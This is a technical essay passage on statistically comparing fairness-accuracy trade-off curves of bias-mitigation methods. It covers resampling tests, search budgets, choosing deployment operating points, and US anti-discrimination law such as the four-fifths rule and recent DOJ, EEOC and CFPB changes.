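In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025, revised October 2026), Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney study how much the training data contribute to the error for a linear model that serves two groups. They measure fairness as the difference between the groups' average squared errors, and each point on the frontier corresponds to a weight on one group's error. They prove a limit on how far the estimated models' group errors can be from their targets, anywhere on the frontier. The limit shrinks with the inverse square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data from both groups. Extra data from the larger group can't make up for a shortage in the smaller one.

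Estimating the model from limited data can also raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even when the weighted total barely changes. A developer who aims for one point on the frontier may therefore get a model with a different balance between the groups. If the developer knows the distribution of each group's characteristics, it is better to sample more from the group that has more weight and more variable characteristics. More equal samples are better when the distribution is unknown and outcomes depend on those characteristics very differently in the two groups.

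These results concern linear regression, with an approximate extension to logistic regression, so they don't give a margin for A or B. But they do show that the usual practice of repeating a run with five seeds on the same training set doesn't measure how much the result depends on which people are in that set. Changing the data split each time, as Han, Chi and colleagues did, measures this as well as the effect of the seed.

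Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, published in November 2026, estimate the limit for any classifier at all, whatever its type. Their method needs no trained classifier, only each person's group and a soft label, meaning the probability that the person's outcome is positive. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate rule is to predict a positive outcome whenever this probability is at least one half. For demographic parity, the best rule moves the threshold in opposite directions for the two groups:

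$$\frac{1}{2} \pm \frac{\lambda}{2\pi_a},$$

where $\pi_a$ is the group's share of the population and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. They estimate the thresholds from one part of the data and the error and gap from the other, so that the same cases don't serve both purposes.

The proofs give a number of cases that is certain to be enough, though fewer may do in practice. This number grows with the square of $\lambda$, so the fair end of the curve is the hardest to estimate precisely. It also grows quickly as a group gets smaller. For the demographic parity threshold, its main term is proportional to $1/\pi_a^4$, so halving a group's share multiplies that term by 16.

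Here too the guarantee covers one value of $\lambda$ at a time. Sharma and colleagues note that it extends to a grid of values fixed in advance, but not directly to their own algorithm, which uses the data to choose the next value. In their experiments, averaged over five runs, the estimated limit varied less than the curves from competing methods and lay at a lower error than all of them except MIFPO, which optimises a different lower bound. On Adult, the soft labels came from a logistic regression, so the estimated limit is only as reliable as that model.

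A limit of this kind can show how much A and B could still improve, but it can't help decide between them, because subtracting each area from the same ideal area leaves the size of the difference unchanged.

### Search effort

*FFB* compared its methods with one batch size, learning rate and network design per dataset, and concluded that HSIC, a penalty on the statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute, offered the best trade-off. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran its seven mitigation methods on seven tabular datasets with seven training configurations. On the Adult dataset, the batch size ranged from 128 to 4,096, the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1, and the network from one hidden layer to four. They also tested each method at three trade-off settings and repeated the runs with different seeds.

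Which method looked best depended on the configuration. On Adult, HSIC was best under the original configuration, but PRemover and DiffDP matched or beat it under others. PRemover, like HSIC, penalises dependence on the protected attribute, and DiffDP penalises the demographic parity gap directly. With the largest batches and the highest learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to converge, and two adversarial methods that had looked mediocre gave good fairness scores. HSIC was also less impressive on COMPAS and German credit. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that this is because HSIC estimates dependence from pairs of cases within a batch, and the batches for those small datasets were small.

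When they pooled all the runs and kept each method's Pareto frontier, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German credit. They conclude that a method can sometimes appear superior only because of the choice of configuration.

The changes of winner are better evidence than the ties. Ganesh and colleagues judged the frontiers by eye, without area scores or statistical tests, and German credit has only 1,000 cases. *FFB* found enough variation on that dataset that seven different methods could look alike. *FFB* also splits its data into only training and test sets, so the pooled frontiers probably include some lucky results, which raise the methods' curves and bring them closer together.

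A method's area score also depends on how many classifiers were tried. In the earlier example, the best of ten equally good classifiers scored about 2 points too high by chance on 1,000 test cases. The best of 50 would score about 0.9 points higher than that. If this happened at every level of fairness from 0.60 to 1.00, the method with the larger search would gain 0.0036 in area from luck alone, which is most of B's lead. Filtering on validation data removes this bias, but the larger search may still have found better models.

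The budgets therefore have to match for batch size, learning rate and network design as well as the trade-off setting. Giving each method the same number of runs can be very different from giving each the same computing time. At Ganesh and colleagues' training times on the KDD census data, ten hours would be enough for about 88 runs of DiffDP but only 59 of HSIC.

A team that has already run its searches can check how much the search budget matters without training more models. It can draw random subsets of, say, 10, 20 and 40 runs from each method, rebuild the curves, and average the areas at each size. If B leads at every size, the search budget is unlikely to explain its lead. If A leads with 10 runs and B with 40, the better method depends on how many runs the user can do.

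### Resampling the difference

The most direct test recomputes the difference in area on resampled test data. It uses only the saved predictions of the trained models.

1. Train both methods on the same data, with the same seeds and budget, and use validation data to decide which models to keep for each seed.
2. Draw a new test set of the original size from the test cases, with replacement. Use the same draw for every model of both methods.
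3. Recompute each model's accuracy and fairness, rebuild both curves with the same ends and joining rule, and subtract A's area from B's. Average the result over the seeds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error due to the test data.
5. Calculate B's lead separately for each seed on the original test set. The standard deviation of these leads, divided by the square root of the number of seeds, is the standard error due to training.
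6. Square the two standard errors, add them, and take the square root.

The variation between seeds already includes a little of the test error, so the combined figure is slightly too large. This makes us less likely to mistake noise for a real difference.

Using the same draw for both methods makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose a model from A and a model from B each find 80 per cent of the positive cases in both groups, with 500 positive cases per group. If their mistakes were unrelated, the difference between their gaps would have a standard error of 0.036. If they disagree on only 10 per cent of the cases, the standard error is 0.020. Resampling each method separately would lose this advantage, and so would working from published tables of predicted against true classes, because those tables don't record which people both models got wrong.

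Suppose that B's lead in area is 0.009, 0.001, 0.007, −0.002 and 0.010 on five seeds. The average is 0.005, with a standard error of 0.0023. If resampling the test data gives a standard error of 0.004, the combined standard error is 0.0046, and a rough 95 per cent interval for B's lead runs from −0.004 to 0.014. The interval includes zero, so the data don't show that B is better.

These results don't show that the methods are equal either. The interval for the difference in average accuracy runs from 1 point in A's favour to 3.5 points in B's. Distinguishing a lead of 0.005 from zero would take about 20 seeds and more than three times as many test cases.

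When the curves cross, the same resamples can give an interval for each signed area. They can also give a single margin of error for the difference in accuracy that applies at every level of fairness at once. To find it, the analyst compares each resample's difference in accuracy with the original difference at every level of fairness, and records the largest gap. The margin is the 95th percentile of these gaps.

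Resampling works poorly when groups are very small. If only one test case belongs to a certain group and occupation, about 37 per cent of the resamples will omit that person, leaving the true positive rate for that group and occupation undefined. Resampling within each group and occupation avoids this, but it draws the same person every time, so the rate appears to have no sampling error. It makes sense to repeat the comparison without these single-person combinations and check whether the same classifier still leads.

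Resampling also cannot detect errors in the group labels, since every resample contains the same errors. Taufiq and colleagues tested a case where only 50 people had a known group and a model guessed the group of 2,000 or more others. When the guesses were less than 90 per cent accurate, intervals that relied on them missed parts of the measured curves. Taufiq and colleagues fixed this by estimating the error in the gap from the 50 known cases and widening the intervals to account for it.

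### The half-point lead on BIOS

On BIOS, DADV has an area of 44.5 and A-ADV has 44.0, in hundredths. *Fair Enough* gives no interval for either area, but the standard deviations it gives for the selected models' accuracy and fairness are large. The A-ADV model with the smallest DTO has an accuracy of 69.7 ± 4.9 and a fairness of 78.8 ± 7.7.

That model strongly affects A-ADV's area because it is at the edge of the wide gap in A-ADV's curve. With accuracy on the horizontal axis, as in the reconstructed curves, a one-point change in the model's fairness changes the area by 0.16 points. If the averages come from five seeds, as in Han and colleagues' other experiments on this dataset, the model's mean fairness has a standard error of 3.4 points. This alone contributes about 0.55 points to the error in A-ADV's area, which is more than DADV's lead.

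If we include the other models and treat all their errors as independent, the difference in area between DADV and A-ADV has a standard error of about 0.9. This rough estimate leaves out the error from the finite test set. It could also be too high, because a seed that yields a less fair model often yields a more accurate one, and the two changes partly cancel in the area. Still, a lead of 0.5 would stand out from the noise only if the estimate were several times too large.

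ADV, at 43.6, is also effectively tied, given how much its fairest model varies between runs. INLP's area is lower than A-ADV's by about five times the standard error of A-ADV's area, estimated by the same rough method, and INLP's own results do not vary between seeds. The published numbers support ranking INLP last, but not any particular order among the three adversarial methods.

The trained models behind these scores are public, so anyone could calculate the missing interval from their predictions without training a new model.

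## Choosing a model to deploy and reporting the comparison

The area under the curve ranks methods over many possible requirements, but an organisation runs one model at one operating point. If its requirement is fixed and known, only performance at that requirement matters. If the requirement lies somewhere within a known range, the partial area over that range is the better comparison. The full area is most useful when the requirement may change after training.

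### A fixed requirement

Suppose a policy requires a fairness of at least 0.80. A's most accurate model that meets this requirement has an accuracy of 0.74 and B's has 0.75, so B is better by one percentage point.

Suppose instead that the policy requires an accuracy of at least 0.77. The fairest trained model that qualifies has a fairness of 0.70 for both methods, but A's has an accuracy of 0.80 and B's has 0.78. If random mixtures are acceptable, A can reach a fairness of 0.75 at an accuracy of 0.77, while B can reach only about 0.74. A is the better choice in both cases, even though B has the larger total area.

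An organisation that needs both a fairness of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.77 can use neither method. It would have to relax one requirement or find another method, such as the invented method D, which has a model with a fairness of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.78.

Because the fairness score is measured with error, the methods should be compared at the requirement plus a safety margin. If the standard error is 0.025, a model with a measured score of exactly 0.80 has roughly an even chance of falling below the requirement in use. For about 95 per cent confidence, its measured score should be about 0.04 above the requirement. At 0.84, mixtures give an accuracy of 0.684 for A and 0.714 for B, so B's lead grows from one point to three. Without mixtures, both methods must use their models at 0.90, where B leads by six points.

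### A requirement within a known range

Suppose a regulator will require a fairness between 0.70 and 0.80 but has not yet picked the figure. With straight lines between models, the partial areas over this range are 0.0770 for A and 0.0765 for B, which correspond to average accuracies of 0.770 and 0.765. A is also less risky, because it would be at most one point less accurate than B, if the figure is 0.80, while B could be two points less accurate than A, if the figure is 0.70.

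For a lender that can't randomise, B is the better choice at any requirement above 0.70 in this range. Moving the range to between 0.75 and 0.85 also favours B, with an average accuracy of 0.743 against 0.730 for A, even with mixtures. Because such a small shift can reverse the ranking, the organisation should take the range from the policy and write it down before looking at the curves.

### A requirement that changes after training

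Sakata and Fukuchi give an example of a company that deploys a large language model with its trade-off set to meet the current AI guidelines. A few months later, the guidelines become stricter and the old setting no longer complies. Retraining a model of that size just to change one setting would be too expensive.

They use "post-hoc controllability" to mean that the operator can change the trade-off after training, with no more computation than it takes to run the model once. EPO and FairBiNN lack it, so ten points on either method's curve require ten trained models, while FairBayes, GFB and YOTO each need only one.

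If every change in fairness requires retraining, the organisation can switch methods each time. It could train A's model for a fairness of 0.70 now and B's model for 0.90 later, so A's performance at 0.90 would never matter. If the organisation chooses a controllable method, it may later use any part of that method's curve, so performance along the whole curve matters.

Suppose A and B were both controllable and the requirement might rise from 0.70 to 0.90. A's accuracy would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, and B's from 0.78 to 0.66. A would have the better average only if the old requirement applied for more than three quarters of the time the model was in use. Comparing the full areas amounts to the same calculation with equal time at every requirement from 0.60 to 1.00. An organisation with a better forecast should use weights based on that forecast.

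FairBayes and GFB change the trade-off by shifting the two groups' decision thresholds away from one half in opposite directions. The signed gap changes in only one direction as this shift grows, so a binary search can find the smallest shift that meets the requirement. The search takes about 14 steps with 10,000 stored probability estimates. The new setting still needs to be checked on data not used in the search.

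Moving thresholds often costs more accuracy than training for fairness from the start. GFB aims to reduce that cost, using a result that Sakata and Fukuchi prove about what happens when the requirement is relaxed. Let $\eta$ be a person's probability of a positive outcome. The accuracy with a permitted gap of $\delta$ is

$$\text{Acc}(\delta) = \text{Acc}(0) + \mathbb{E}\big[\,|2\eta - 1| \;\text{for each person whose decision changes}\,\big],$$

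where people whose decision stays the same count as zero. Suppose the strictest setting puts one group's threshold at 0.70. Someone with a probability of 0.68 is refused, and that decision is right 32 per cent of the time. A slightly looser requirement lowers the threshold to 0.65, and the new decision is right 68 per cent of the time, a gain of 0.36. Someone with a probability of 0.52 has to wait until the threshold is almost back to one half, and the gain is then only 0.04. Accuracy therefore recovers fastest when many people's estimates lie close to the strictest threshold, and GFB trains the network to arrange them that way while still predicting well.

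Each controllable method has drawbacks. GFB handles only two groups and two outcomes and does not yet cover equalized odds. Its thresholds differ by group, so the operator must know each person's group at the time of the decision. Dosovitskiy and Djolonga found that a YOTO network typically has to be about twice as wide to match separately trained models, so every decision takes more computation.

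### Requirements that come from the law

The four-fifths rule, the best-known numerical requirement in American discrimination law, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate.

The four-fifths rule sets a threshold for the ratio of selection rates, so it doesn't correspond to a fairness score of 0.80, which is based on the gap between the rates. Suppose one employer selects 90 per cent of one group and 72 per cent of another. The gap is 0.18 and the ratio is exactly 0.80, so the employer passes. A second employer selects 10 per cent and 5 per cent. The gap is 0.05, but the ratio is 0.50, so this employer fails despite having the better fairness score. To apply the rule, an analyst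 has to redraw the curve with the ratio on the fairness axis. The new curve has to be a staircase because the mixture proof does not cover ratios.

Newer rules also use selection rates, and Cen and colleagues expect courts to favour demographic parity for this reason. They cite New York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools.

Failing the four-fifths rule does not by itself decide a case. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination, a claim about unequal effects has three steps. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant must show that a less discriminatory alternative was available.

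Cen and colleagues map these steps onto a performance-fairness plot. The first step establishes the contested model's fairness gap, the second establishes its performance, and the third establishes whether another model could have had a smaller gap and performed at least as well. No such alternative exists if the contested model is on the frontier, but if it is far from the frontier, the employer could probably have found one with a fraction of the resources it used.

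Suppose an employer runs a model with a fairness of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.77, with fairness now based on selection rates. A's model at (0.70, 0.80) is both fairer and more accurate, which makes it a strong candidate for an alternative. If the employer instead runs the unmitigated model at (0.60, 0.82), A's model is 10 points fairer but 2 points less accurate, so whether it qualifies depends on how much less accurate an alternative may be.

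The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel takes a strict view in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026). It argues that an alternative must be "equally effective", including in its cost, and that the claimant loses if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. On that reading, A's model would probably not count as an alternative to the unmitigated one, and even a model that dominated the employer's might not count if its lead were within the margin of error.

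The opinion could also weaken the approach of Cen and colleagues, who estimate where the frontier lies without training a full-sized alternative, because the Office of Legal Counsel would require the claimant to identify a specific practice and prove that it works equally well. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how courts would receive an estimated frontier, but suggest that it could at least support a request for more access to the model and data. Their method needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

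The same opinion calls the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional but acknowledges that they are "still in effect today". According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The federal agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, and it would leave the three steps in place because Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. An employer who relies on the four-fifths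 rule should check the rule's status before each deployment.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its equal credit opportunity rule, effective 21 July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. But mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws still recognise them for other loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

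Mitigation can itself create legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. By that reasoning, an employer who strengthened a mitigation setting to even out hiring by race could be breaking the law. Separate thresholds for each group, as in FairBayes and GFB, carry more risk because they use the protected attribute in the decision itself. Cen and colleagues note that some people would already treat any algorithm with such an input as possible intentional discrimination. An American employer may therefore be unable to use the easiest way to adjust a model after training.

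### What to report

Readers with different requirements need different parts of the curve, and a published comparison should let each of them find the relevant part. It should include:

1. The performance and fairness metrics, and how the analyst combined the gaps between groups and classes into one score.
2. Every setting tried for each method, including batch sizes, learning rates, network designs and seeds, with the total computing time and the rule for choosing a saved version within each run.
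3. The data used to remove dominated models, and the separate data used to measure the rest.
4. The joining rule, and whether users would have to accept random decisions to reach the points between models.
5. The range, the end points, the reference point and any weights, with a note of which measure is on the horizontal axis.
6. The area for each method, with an interval for the difference between them.
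7. The curve itself, both as a plot and as a table of operating points.
8. Every crossing point, with the largest lead on each side of it.
9. For every model and seed, the number of people from each group with each combination of true and predicted class.

Readers can use the counts in the last item to compute a different fairness measure. For the lender in the first example, the counts give approval rates of 68 and 44 per cent, a ratio of 0.65. An employer with the same counts would fail the four-fifths rule, but readers could not work that out from the equal opportunity score of 0.90 alone. Where privacy allows, the team should also release the individual predictions, because readers need them to test the difference between two methods on the same resampled cases.

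A short report on A and B, with invented details of the experiment, could read as follows:

> Methods A and B each used 40 combinations of settings and five seeds, with the same batch sizes, learning rates and network designs. Performance is accuracy. Fairness is 1 minus the quadratic mean, over classes, of the difference in true positive rate between the two groups. Models were selected on validation data and scored on 2,000 separate test cases. Straight lines join the models, so reaching a point between two models requires choosing between them at random. Both curves run from the same unmitigated model (fairness 0.60, accuracy 0.82) to a constant classifier (1.00, 0.30). The area is measured under the curve down to zero accuracy, with fairness on the horizontal axis and equal weight on every fairness requirement. It is 0.270 for A and 0.275 for B. The 95 per cent interval for B's lead runs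 from −0.004 to 0.014, so the results do not show which method is better on average. The curves cross at a fairness of 0.767. A leads by up to 2 points of accuracy below the crossing, and B leads by up to 6 points above it. For users who need a single trained model, A leads only up to a fairness of 0.70. At a required fairness of 0.80, B's accuracy is 0.75 and A's is 0.74. At a required accuracy of 0.77, the fairest trained model from each method has a fairness of 0.70, and A's is 2 points more accurate. The accompanying files contain the curves, the operating points, all the settings, the computing times and the counts for every model.
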